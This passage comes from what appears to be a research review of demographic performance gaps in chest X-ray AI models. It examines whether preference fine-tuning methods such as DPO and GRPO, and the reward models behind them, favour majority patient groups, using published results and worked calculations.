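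More medical pretraining improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps between groups. Adding CheXpert to ChestX-ray14 for pretraining raised one model's AUROC from 0.800 to 0.814 and reduced its sex gap from 0.016 to 0.013 and its race gap from 0.031 to 0.028. Fine-tuning on racially balanced data also narrowed gaps, but the differences between the two kinds of pretraining mostly remained. Preference fine-tuning comes even later, so balancing its data may not undo what the model learned in earlier stages.

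Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, tested whether improving a late stage of training also narrows subgroup gaps. They left the foundation model Rad-DINO unchanged and trained three kinds of adapter on top of it, ranging from a simple linear layer to attention pooling, which combines information from several of the model's layers. Attention pooling gave the best AUROC on all eight labels. For pneumonia, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the linear layer, but it widened the gaps between racial groups. For lung lesions, it narrowed them. Only the gaps between frontal and side views narrowed fairly consistently as the adapters improved. The experiment used one dataset and no preference pairs, but it shows that a late stage can improve average performance on every label while widening some gaps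 and narrowing others.

Bhosale and colleagues found much larger gaps by age than by sex in models that write reports. LLaVA-Rad's GREEN scores differed by 16.9 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring age groups, by 8.0 between racial groups and by 2.3 between men and women. The age figure is less certain than it looks because they list only 87 reports for patients under 45.

### Whether rarity explains the gaps

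Rarity in the training data does not by itself determine which patients a model serves worst. White patients are the largest group in MIMIC-CXR, yet none of the models that Bhosale and colleagues tested scored highest on them. Scores were almost always highest for Black patients, who had fewer than half as many training images. The researchers also write that several models perform worse for White patients, but their breakdown by group supports the more modest claim that no model scores highest on White patients.

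Chance may contribute to this pattern. White patients supplied 1,381 of the 2,000 test reports, and the averages of the smaller groups vary more, so one of them is more likely to score highest. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every model read the same test images. Still, the result was similar in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, where people over 65 were by far the largest age group and no model scored highest on them.

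Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude the opposite, that performance closely follows each group's share of the data, but their own results for men and women do not support this. They trained a separate classifier on each of three datasets and averaged each classifier's AUROC over six labels.

| Dataset | Share of women | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Gap |
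|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 34% | 0.798 | 0.853 | 0.055 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 45% | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.032 |
| PadChest | 53% | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.045 |

Scores were lower for women even in PadChest, where they were the majority, and the gap was larger there than in ChestX-ray14, where they were a minority. The age results only partly support the idea that models do worse on groups with less data. Patients under 40 accounted for only 6% of the PadChest images and had the lowest AUROC, 0.68. But AUROC was 0.82 for patients over 65, who accounted for 63% of the images, and 0.97 for those aged 40 to 64, who had half as many.

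Two other results also suggest that differences in group size don't fully explain performance gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, although the two groups were similar in size. In dermatology, *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) notes that an uneven mix of skin tones in one dataset did not always lead to bias.

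Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment remains good evidence that a severe shortage of images does harm, but a group's share of the data does not reliably predict how well a model performs on that group. The usual remedy, showing the model rare groups more often, therefore has uneven effects. When Bhosale and colleagues balanced the training data this way, the age gap on RadGraph-F1 was 7.5 points, compared with 20.0 for LLaVA-Rad, but the race gap on GREEN was 15.3 points, compared with 8.0 for LLaVA-Rad.

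In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a related method, which gives rare groups more weight in the loss, cut the accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 3.8 points to 1.2. But the model was right only 53% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the researchers trained it once. The test set also had only about 86 Hispanic patients, so the accuracy estimate for that group has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

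### Worse labels

A model can also perform worse for a group because the labels it was trained on are less accurate for that group. To check label quality, Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists each review 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both datasets. For CheXpert, at least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 images, and in 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. The labelling program had often misread phrases such as "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as evidence of pneumonia.

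The sample contained equal numbers of images for each of six labels, so it does not give the error rate for the whole dataset. It also was not broken down by patient group, so it does not show whether labels are worse for some patients than for others. If they are, ordinary tests can miss the resulting performance gap. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and the labels record it in 90 patients in group A but only 60 in group B. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly detects 90% of the disease in group A and 60% in group B. Measured against test labels with the same flaw, its sensitivity is 100% in both groups, so the test does not reveal the 30-point gap.

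Later training will not correct such errors if it relies on the same labels. If a program misreads a report, a correctness reward based on its label would reward the model for repeating the error. A judge that compares full reports could avoid that mistake, because most of the disputed CheXpert reports were correct even though their labels were wrong. But it could not supply a finding that the radiologist had left out.

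### Differences in prevalence and acquisition

A group's share of the images can differ from its share of the disease cases. Khan and colleagues suggest that some models do well on Black patients because several of the less common diseases in CheXpert are most prevalent among them, so a higher proportion of their images are positive examples of those diseases. Larrazabal and colleagues removed this difference between the sexes by giving both equal numbers of cases, but most studies of existing datasets cannot do this.

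How common a finding is in each patient group also affects a model's scores. In Bhosale and colleagues' test reports, an automatic labeller marked fluid around the lungs as present in 82% of reports for Black patients, 78% for White patients and 70% for Asian patients. A model that reported fluid for everyone would be right most often for Black patients. Preference fine-tuning that made a model report fluid more often could therefore change a gap in report scores even if the model became no better at recognising fluid in anyone.

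Differences in how and where staff take images can also contribute to gaps between patient groups. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four datasets an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Scanners, image processing and text on the image can all reveal the source. If patient groups usually get different scanners or views, a model that performs poorly on one scanner or view will perform worse for some groups, regardless of their anatomy.

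Performance also fell sharply when classifiers were tested at a different hospital. A classifier trained on PadChest had an average AUROC of 0.94 on that dataset but only 0.58 on MIMIC-CXR. When Rafferty and Rajan kept the cut-offs from the original hospital, most classifiers had very high sensitivity and very low specificity elsewhere, because they labelled nearly every patient positive. The researchers did not compare patient groups across hospitals, but a small gap at one hospital is weak evidence of a small gap at another.

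### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that helps a model predict the answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Demographic attributes could serve as shortcuts, since models can detect them. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI models can identify patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, the result also held on outside data, and differences in age or tissue density did not explain it. The models could still identify race from images so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical.

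A model can encode race without using it to diagnose disease. Gupta and colleagues found that race was easiest to predict from the late layers of Rad-DINO, with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.87 for the early layers. But adapters that used the early layers had the largest performance gaps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the race information itself caused the gaps.

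FairLLaVA, Bhosale and colleagues' remedy, nevertheless works by removing demographic information during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A small classifier learns to guess each patient's age band, sex and race from the report model's internal state. The report model then learns to write reports while making those guesses uninformative. The penalty for each attribute is

$$L_{\mathrm{DIM}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

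where $B$ is the number of patients in a training batch, $a_i$ is patient $i$'s attribute, $h_i$ is the model's internal state for that patient's image, and $\phi$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attribute. The first term uses the patient's own image and the second uses other patients' images. Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier always gives the correct sex a probability of 0.9. The first term is then −0.11 and the average in the second is about −1.20, so the penalty is about 1.1. If the classifier can do no better than 0.5 for everyone, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

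FairLLaVA had smaller age gaps than LLaVA-Rad on both RadGraph-F1 (5.6 points against 20.0) and GREEN (12.3 against 16.9), and its overall GREEN score was only 1.5 points lower. Its race gap on GREEN was larger, but when the researchers compared racial groups only among patients of the same sex and age band, FairLLaVA's gap was smaller (4.8 points against 6.3). Confounding, which Mukherjee and colleagues raised as a concern about classifiers, can thus also reverse a conclusion about a report-writing model.

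Removing demographic information can lower report quality when that information overlaps with signs of disease, as age often does. In one test, the researchers trained the demographic classifier first and kept it fixed while they adjusted the report model. Report quality was lower than when the two were trained together, which the researchers attribute to the loss of clinically useful features along with information about age. Preference pairs don't penalize a model for using demographic information. If reports that mention an enlarged heart are usually preferred for older patients, a model could learn to rely on signs of age instead of heart size.

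## Does training on averaged rankings favour the majority?

Subgroup gaps exist before preference fine-tuning, and there is a simple argument that this stage makes them worse:

1. The training loss is an average over preference pairs.
2. Large patient groups supply most of the pairs.
3. The outputs that suit large groups differ from those that suit small groups, or the model learns them sooner.
4. Therefore, small groups gain less from the training, or lose.

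The first two premises are broadly true. The third is true of raters who want different things, but it is usually false of patients, who all need a correct report. The preference-learning experiments that support it used film reviews, chatbot answers and simulated raters, not medical data.

### Who supplies the pairs

Premise 1 follows from the formulas for the reward-model and DPO losses, which weight each group by its share of the preference pairs. But a group's influence on the model can differ from its weight in the loss, because pairs the model already orders correctly have less effect on its training.

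Whether premise 2 holds depends on the attribute. In Hein and colleagues' pipeline, each X-ray produced one pair and very few pairs were dropped as ties, so a group's share of the pairs was close to its share of the images. In MIMIC-CXR, White patients are a clear majority, but almost half of the images are of women. The argument could therefore apply to race in that dataset but hardly at all to sex.

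### When raters disagree

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with probability 0.2. A reward model trained without data on who ranked each pair fits the data best by predicting the pooled probability, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. That is 0.14 away from the majority's preference and 0.56 away from the minority's, four times as far.

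Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, generalised this into what they call an impossibility result. They compared a model trained on pooled rankings with the best possible model for one group of raters, and proved that the pooled model falls short, as measured by that group's own reward:

$$\text{shortfall}_u \ge C\,\epsilon_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the feedback, $\epsilon_u$ measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and $C$ collects constants, including the penalty weight $\beta$. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences, and more data does not remove it. But the theorem compares the pooled model with an ideal one, not with the model before training, so it doesn't imply that training leaves the minority worse off. When the groups agree, $\epsilon_u$ is zero,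 and so is the guaranteed shortfall.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the effect, first by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed longer than the minority wanted. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes. The last column shows the reward model's average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by group size.

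| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average over raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model ranked most of the minority's pairs in the wrong order. Average accuracy across raters was the same as with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the problem. Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had already occurred at 2 to 1, so a group doesn't have to be rare to be outweighed.

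The researchers then used such reward models to train Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers from before and after this training. A win rate of 50% for the trained version would mean no change. When the two groups were the same size, the win rate judged by the second group's preferences was 52% to 54% across three datasets. When that group was outnumbered 10 to 1, its win rate was 45% to 46%, while the majority's was 54% to 56%. Training therefore seems to have made the answers worse for the minority, rather than just improving them less. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so any one of these figures could be due to chance, but the direction was the same in all three datasets.

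Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each cluster of raters and then trains for the worst-off cluster. It reached win rates of 56% to 60% for the second group. So a single model can satisfy both groups better than one trained on pooled rankings, at least when their preferences are not directly opposed.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Even an accurate reward model can lead to a model that almost ignores the minority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. It follows from the formula for the best possible model, on which DPO is also based. With two possible answers, the rescaling in that formula cancels and the odds are

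$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

If a share $s$ of raters prefers $y_1$, the Bradley-Terry model sets the difference in rewards, $r_1-r_2$, to $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives both answers the same probability, 60% of raters prefer the first, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the first answer become $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer about 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the share would be 60%, matching the raters. With Hein and colleagues' value of 0.05, it would be 99.97%.

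The result also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gives the preferred answer only 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the fine-tuned model gives it 14% of the time, despite 60% support. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from language models and found that the starting model often gave one response in a pair nearly all of the probability. They suggest that differences in length may explain this, since longer texts have much lower probabilities.

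These figures apply to a model trained to the optimum with an accurate reward model. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the effect. Xiao and colleagues also point out that real reward models tend to overfit their training pairs, and that $\beta$ may then partly correct the rewards, in which case its distorting effect would be fairly small.

Pooled rankings don't always favour the majority, however. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the rankings but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that, if every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared, a reward model orders outputs by Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others.

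Suppose 55% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so B averages 72.5% and gets the highest reward, even though the majority prefers A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda voting, but in this case it keeps the minority's last choice from winning.

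### Two recent tests

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested reward learning on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. One third preferred concise answers, one third detailed and one third technical. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group on 56.2% of comparisons and with the worst-served on 40.3%. Using a separate reward model for each of three preference clusters raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

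The experiment is weak evidence that averaging rankings favours the majority. All three groups had 20 raters, so group size can't explain why the group labelled "majority" did best. The single reward model's overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had learned little that applied to new raters. Only a quarter of the raters were in the test set, which left about 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for each accuracy. The researchers also did not use the reward model to train a language model.

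In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO on two datasets of real people's rankings, both of which record the raters' education. For each test pair, they calculated a margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A higher margin means the model favours the rater's choice more strongly. In both datasets, education groups with few raters tended to have lower margins than the average.

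This is closer to the claim in premise 4, but the researchers did not report each education group's margins before DPO, so the differences may have existed already. A margin can also rise without any gain in accuracy, when the model becomes more confident about pairs it already ordered correctly, and it depends on the length of the responses. The test sample had 425 examples per dataset, which leaves few for the smallest groups.

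MixDPO replaces the fixed $\beta$ in the DPO loss with a range of values, because some preferences are stronger than others. On a dataset with diverse raters, margins held steady or rose in every demographic group compared with DPO. This is good for small groups, but large groups gained too, so it doesn't establish that the gaps narrowed. Overall quality did not improve consistently either. One version of MixDPO raised the share of answers preferred to the SFT model's from 51.1% to 62.3% on that dataset, but lowered it from 69.3% to 58.2% on another.

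### Why patients are not like raters

The main objection to applying these results to medicine is that they concern groups of raters, who can disagree about which output is better, whereas patients in every group need a correct report. The impossibility theorem's $\epsilon_u$ would then be zero. Pairs from the larger group could even help the smaller one by teaching the model to recognise fluid in everyone.

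On questions of fact, preference collapse can make a model more or less accurate than the judge it learns from. Suppose a judge ranks the correct report first 60% of the time. By the same calculation that turned 60% support into 98%, the model will be right 98% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time for some group, and the model learns that group's cases separately, the model will be right only 2% of the time. The size of a patient group therefore matters less than whether the judge ranks that group's reports correctly more than 50% of the time.

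A similar argument about GRPO is also much weaker for medical imaging. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that GRPO favours common preferences because it compares rewards as though they all came from the same kind of user. Their version compares each reward with a running average for the user's cluster. It chose the right film from four options 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO. These figures are averages over users, so they don't show whether minorities benefited. In medical imaging, all the outputs that GRPO compares for one input describe the same patient, so other patients' rewards don't affect the comparison.

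### When the argument still applies to patients

The argument does apply if the right output differs between two patient groups and the model can't tell the groups apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps with college applications. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The rankings record which answer each user preferred but not how much depended on it. If the reward model doesn't know a user's income, training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

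An invented medical example works the same way. Suppose a small spot on the lung calls for a follow-up scan in heavy smokers but not in other patients. The two groups' X-rays look alike, the prompt leaves out smoking history, and heavy smokers make up 20% of these patients. A model that learns these proportions during SFT and samples its answers accordingly recommends no follow-up 80% of the time in both groups. It is right for 80% of the other patients and 20% of the heavy smokers, or 68% of patients overall.

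In the preference data, "no follow-up" wins 80% of the pairs. By the formula for two answers, fine-tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of that answer from 4:1 to about 4,000,000:1. The model is then right for almost all of the other patients and almost none of the smokers. Average accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, while the gap widens from 60 points to 100. The widening depends partly on how the model chooses its answers, since a model that always gave its most likely answer would have had the 100-point gap before preference fine-tuning. Adding smoking history to the instructions would let the model give each group the right answer.

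Being able to tell groups apart can be a disadvantage when the right output is the same for everyone but the training data contain more errors for one group. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) analyses this for classifiers whose training labels miss disease in one group. A classifier that can distinguish the groups learns a separate and worse rule for the mislabelled group, while one that can't performs worse for all of them.

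*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on the same question. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive images as negative, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on clean data. When a patient's group was hard to identify from the image (AUROC below 0.9), they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, because the correct labels in the other group mostly made up for the errors. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group and changed little for the other.

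*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density on mammograms, found that a group's size and how easily a model can identify it affect the harm from bad labels in different ways, so a group's share of the data is not enough to predict that harm. None of these experiments involved preference pairs, but the same reasoning should apply to a judge that often ranks one group's reports wrongly.

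| Situation | Model can tell the groups apart | Model cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same right output, equally good rankings | No conflict | No conflict |
| Different right outputs | Each group can get its own output | The larger group's output tends to win |
| Same right output, worse rankings for the smaller group | Errors fall mainly on the smaller group | The larger group's correct rankings dilute the errors |

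Models can identify race from chest X-rays almost perfectly, so bad rankings are probably the more serious risk for race. Hidden conflicts are more likely to involve facts missing from the image, such as symptoms or medical history.

### Whether the model learns the majority first

The second part of premise 3 is that even if every group needs the same output, the model may learn to produce it sooner for some groups than for others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied what determines how fast DPO learns. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no when asked whether it would say a given statement. The statements reflected personality traits and beliefs, such as agreeableness or utilitarianism. They adjusted only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into words.

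The model learned some traits more easily because its internal states for "yes" and "no" statements were already far apart. The training loss fell faster for those traits, whether the researchers trained on one trait at a time or two together. The mathematics behind this can also be used to test the argument about patient groups.

Suppose the task is to say whether an X-ray shows fluid, and each group has equal numbers of images with and without it. Let $b_g$ be the average internal state for group $g$'s images with fluid minus the average for those without. In Im and Li's setting, the first DPO update moves the model in the direction of the average of these differences. They gave each trait equal weight. Weighting patient groups by their share of the pairs, $p_g$, gives

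$$\bar b = \sum_g p_g\, b_g, \qquad \text{gain for group } g \;\propto\; \bar b \cdot b_g$$

The dot product is large when the update points in the direction that group $g$ needs, and negative when it points the other way. If the groups split 90:10 and their signals are equally strong, the gains from the first update depend on how similar the signals are:

| Signals for fluid in the two groups | Gain, majority | Gain, minority |
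|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Opposite | 0.8 | −0.8 |

When the signals are identical, a minority with a tenth of the pairs gains as much as the majority. When they are unrelated, it gains one-ninth as much. It loses only if the signals conflict enough that their cosine is below about −0.11. Fluid around the lungs looks broadly similar in most people, so the first row probably describes that finding better than the last. Researchers could check this by calculating $b_g$ for each patient group in a real model.

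The strength of the signal also matters. If the signal points in the same direction in both groups but is half as strong in one, that group gains half as much from the first update, even if it supplies most of the pairs. A group could therefore fall behind because disease is harder to see on its images, rather than because it makes up a small share of the data. This fits the evidence from classifiers, where a group's share of the data poorly predicted how well a model performed on that group.

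The formula covers only the first update, and a group that learns more slowly at first may catch up later. Im and Li's experiments also involved yes-or-no answers to statements, not reports on images.

### Badly fitted pairs count for more

DPO gives a pair less weight once the model has learned it, which helps slow groups to catch up. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the weight is

$$w = \sigma(-m)$$

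where $m$, the margin, is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss and starts at zero for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate.

Suppose a majority supplies 90% of the pairs and a minority 10%. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the minority supplies 10% of the total. Now suppose the model learns the majority's pairs until their margins reach 3, while the minority's margins remain at 0. The majority's pairs have a weight of $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$ and the minority's still have 0.5. The minority's share of the total weight is then

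$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.047 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.54$$

or about 54%. The same thing happens when developers train a reward model, because its loss has the same form. So although premise 1 is true of the loss, a group's influence on the model can grow well beyond its share of the pairs.

However, a margin of 3 is large. With $\beta = 0.05$, the chosen report's log-probability must rise by 60 relative to the rejected one's to reach it. In the invented example of the patient with the breathing tube, the relative change was 12 and the margin only 0.6. If the majority's margins stopped at 0.6, the minority's share of the weight would rise only from 10% to 14%. Short training with a small $\beta$ may therefore end before the correction has much effect.

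More weight also doesn't help a group if the model can't distinguish its cases from the majority's. In the example of smokers and lung spots, the smokers' pairs and the majority's pairs push the model toward opposite answers, and training settles where the two pushes are equal. At that point, the smokers' pairs supply half of the total weight even though they are only 20% of the pairs, and the model still gives smokers the wrong answer.

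### Mislabelled pairs keep their weight

The weighting also amplifies labelling mistakes. If a judge has marked the worse report as chosen, a model that has learned to recognise good reports will score the rejected report higher. The margin is then negative and the weight is close to 1. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, warn that DPO can therefore increase the influence of wrong labels when the model already ranks the reports correctly. They cite studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels, from both human and AI judges.

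Suppose the minority supplies 10% of the pairs, and a fifth of those are reversed, with the worse report marked as preferred. The model has learned everything else well, so correct pairs have a margin of 3 and reversed pairs have a margin of −3. The reversed pairs are only 2% of the data, but they carry 29% of the total weight and 83% of the weight on the minority's own pairs. The extra weight on the minority's pairs would then mostly push the model towards worse reports.

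Liang and colleagues also calculated where training on noisy labels ends up. If a judge without labelling errors would prefer the better output with probability $P$, and errors reverse a share $\eta$ of the labels, the model learns the probability

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.9 in two patient groups that the model can tell apart, and errors reverse 5% of the labels in one group and 25% in the other. The model learns to prefer the better output with a probability of 86% in the first group and 70% in the second, even if both groups supply the same number of pairs. Both figures are above 50%, so the errors weaken the learned preference without reversing it.

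Liang and colleagues show that discarding pairs with a high loss is an unreliable way to remove wrong labels in ordinary DPO. If errors reverse 30% of the labels and raters prefer the better output only 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a correct pair has a lower loss than a reversed one. Their method, ROPO, changes the loss to give pairs less weight when the label strongly conflicts with the model's probabilities, then removes the pairs with the highest losses. *PLC-DPO* (2026) lists several other methods that smooth, reweight or filter doubtful labels.

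Any filter that discards high-loss pairs could harm a small patient group, because correct pairs also have a high loss if the model hasn't learned to read that group's images. If the group needs a different output from the majority, its correct pairs can look exactly like labelling errors. ROPO's weighting protects pairs with margins near zero, but not those that contradict what the model has learned from other patients. Before discarding high-loss pairs, developers could check whether they come disproportionately from one patient group and have radiologists review a sample alongside the images.

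## How reward models' errors are spread across groups

Wrong rankings harm one patient group more than another if the judge makes most of its mistakes on that group's reports. Several research teams have audited reward models for unequal treatment of groups, but they measured different things, and some of the inequalities they found would not affect training.

### Average scores and ranking accuracy

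A reward model can give one group's outputs lower scores on average, or it can pick the better of two outputs less often for one group. For group $g$, the average score $S_g$ and the ranking accuracy $A_g$ are

$$S_g = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid g\big], \qquad A_g = P\big(r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-) \mid g\big)$$

where $y^+$ here means the output that is really better, whether or not a judge marked it as chosen.

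Suppose a reward model scores a good and a bad report for each of two patients, a man and a woman. It gives the man's reports 3 and 1 and the woman's 2 and 0. Her average is a point lower, but the model ranks both pairs correctly. A second reward model gives the man's reports the same scores, but gives the woman's good report 1 and her bad report 3. The averages are equal, but it ranks the woman's reports in the wrong order. Only the second reward model would train a report model to write worse reports for women, but a comparison of average scores would flag the first instead.

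*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model as fair if it is equally likely to rank a pair of responses correctly in every group.

### Why a constant cancels

Suppose a reward model adds a constant, $c(x)$, to the score of every output for one input, perhaps because the X-ray shows an older patient. If developers use the scores to build preference pairs for DPO, the constant changes nothing, because the same report still has the highest score. In GRPO, the constant raises each reward and the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation as it was:

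$$\frac{(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1 + c, \dots, r_G + c)} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} = A_i$$

It also cancels in the older kind of reinforcement learning, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 removes the common factor $e^{c/\beta}$.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the constant either, so a reward model's scores for two different patients have no guaranteed common scale.

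A reward model might instead shrink the differences between scores for one group, say by half. The responses' order stays the same, so DPO is unaffected, and GRPO divides the change out. But in the older kind of reinforcement learning, halving the differences has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight $\beta$, so the fine-tuned model would improve less for that group.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a real reward model's bias cancels. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race (Black or White) or gender, in cases where this should not affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers then scored the same response under both prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model.

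| Difference in score for the same response | Response written for the White or male prompt | Response written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White prompt minus Black prompt | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Male prompt minus female prompt | 0.38 | 0.09 |

If the bias were constant, the two columns would be equal. Their average, about 0.24 for both race and gender, is the part that cancels. The rest is a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender that a response receives under the prompt it was written for, and this bonus can change which response is preferred. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the response written for the prompt would be preferred over an otherwise equally good one about 52% of the time for race and 54% for gender.

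These effects are small on any one comparison, but training repeats them over many. When Demir and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with this reward model, the responses to paired prompts diverged.

### Where average scores still matter

Differences in groups' average scores matter when someone compares outputs for different patients. This is most likely to happen in filtering, where developers keep only training examples that score above a cut-off. Suppose two groups' reports are equally good and each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but one group's scores are 0.5 lower on average. A cut-off that keeps half of the higher-scoring group's reports then keeps only 31% of the other's. The groups would also be treated differently if a hospital used the scores to decide which AI-written reports a radiologist should check. The 0.5 difference doesn't affect which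 of several reports on one X-ray scores best, because it lowers all their scores equally.

Average scores also matter when the group is a feature of the output instead of the input, as in image generation. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' scores for pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, generally scored pictures of White people highest. The researchers then used reward models to improve pictures generated from prompts that mentioned no race. After this step with either HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled as White more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people.

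Because the pictures are alternative outputs for the same prompt, a gap in average scores between groups is also a ranking error. The closest medical parallel would be choosing which synthetic X-rays to add to a training set. Report writing is different because all the candidate reports describe the same patient's X-ray.

### Audits of average scores

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of average scores. It tested eight reward models on abstracts of scientific papers, using eight academic fields, such as physics, economics and quantitative biology, as the groups, with 2,000 papers in each. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the reward model scored the paper's actual abstract. The researchers assumed that these abstracts were equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should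 give every field the same average score.

No reward model gave all eight fields the same average score. Depending on the model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 possible pairs of fields had significantly different averages. With 16,000 abstracts, though, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that an abstract's field explained between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores.

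The benchmark has only one response per prompt, so it contains no rankings. The differences between fields could consist entirely of constants that cancel in training. The fields are also academic subjects, which have little to do with sex, age or race.

In the post-training part of *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score correct answers to reasoning problems that were written in either standard American English or African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. The answer to each problem was worded identically in both versions, so a reward model that responded only to meaning would give both the same score.

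The average difference in scores between standard English and African American Language was statistically significant for eight of the ten reward models. Every reward model scored standard English higher on some tasks and African American Language higher on others. Averaged over the reward models, scores were 0.43 higher for standard English on algorithm problems, but 0.14 higher for African American Language on planning problems and 0.08 higher on logic problems, with no clear difference in mathematics. None of the pooled differences exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also changed with training. One 8-billion-parameter reward model scored standard English 0.41 higher, while a version built on the instruction-tuned model scored African American Language 0.19 higher.

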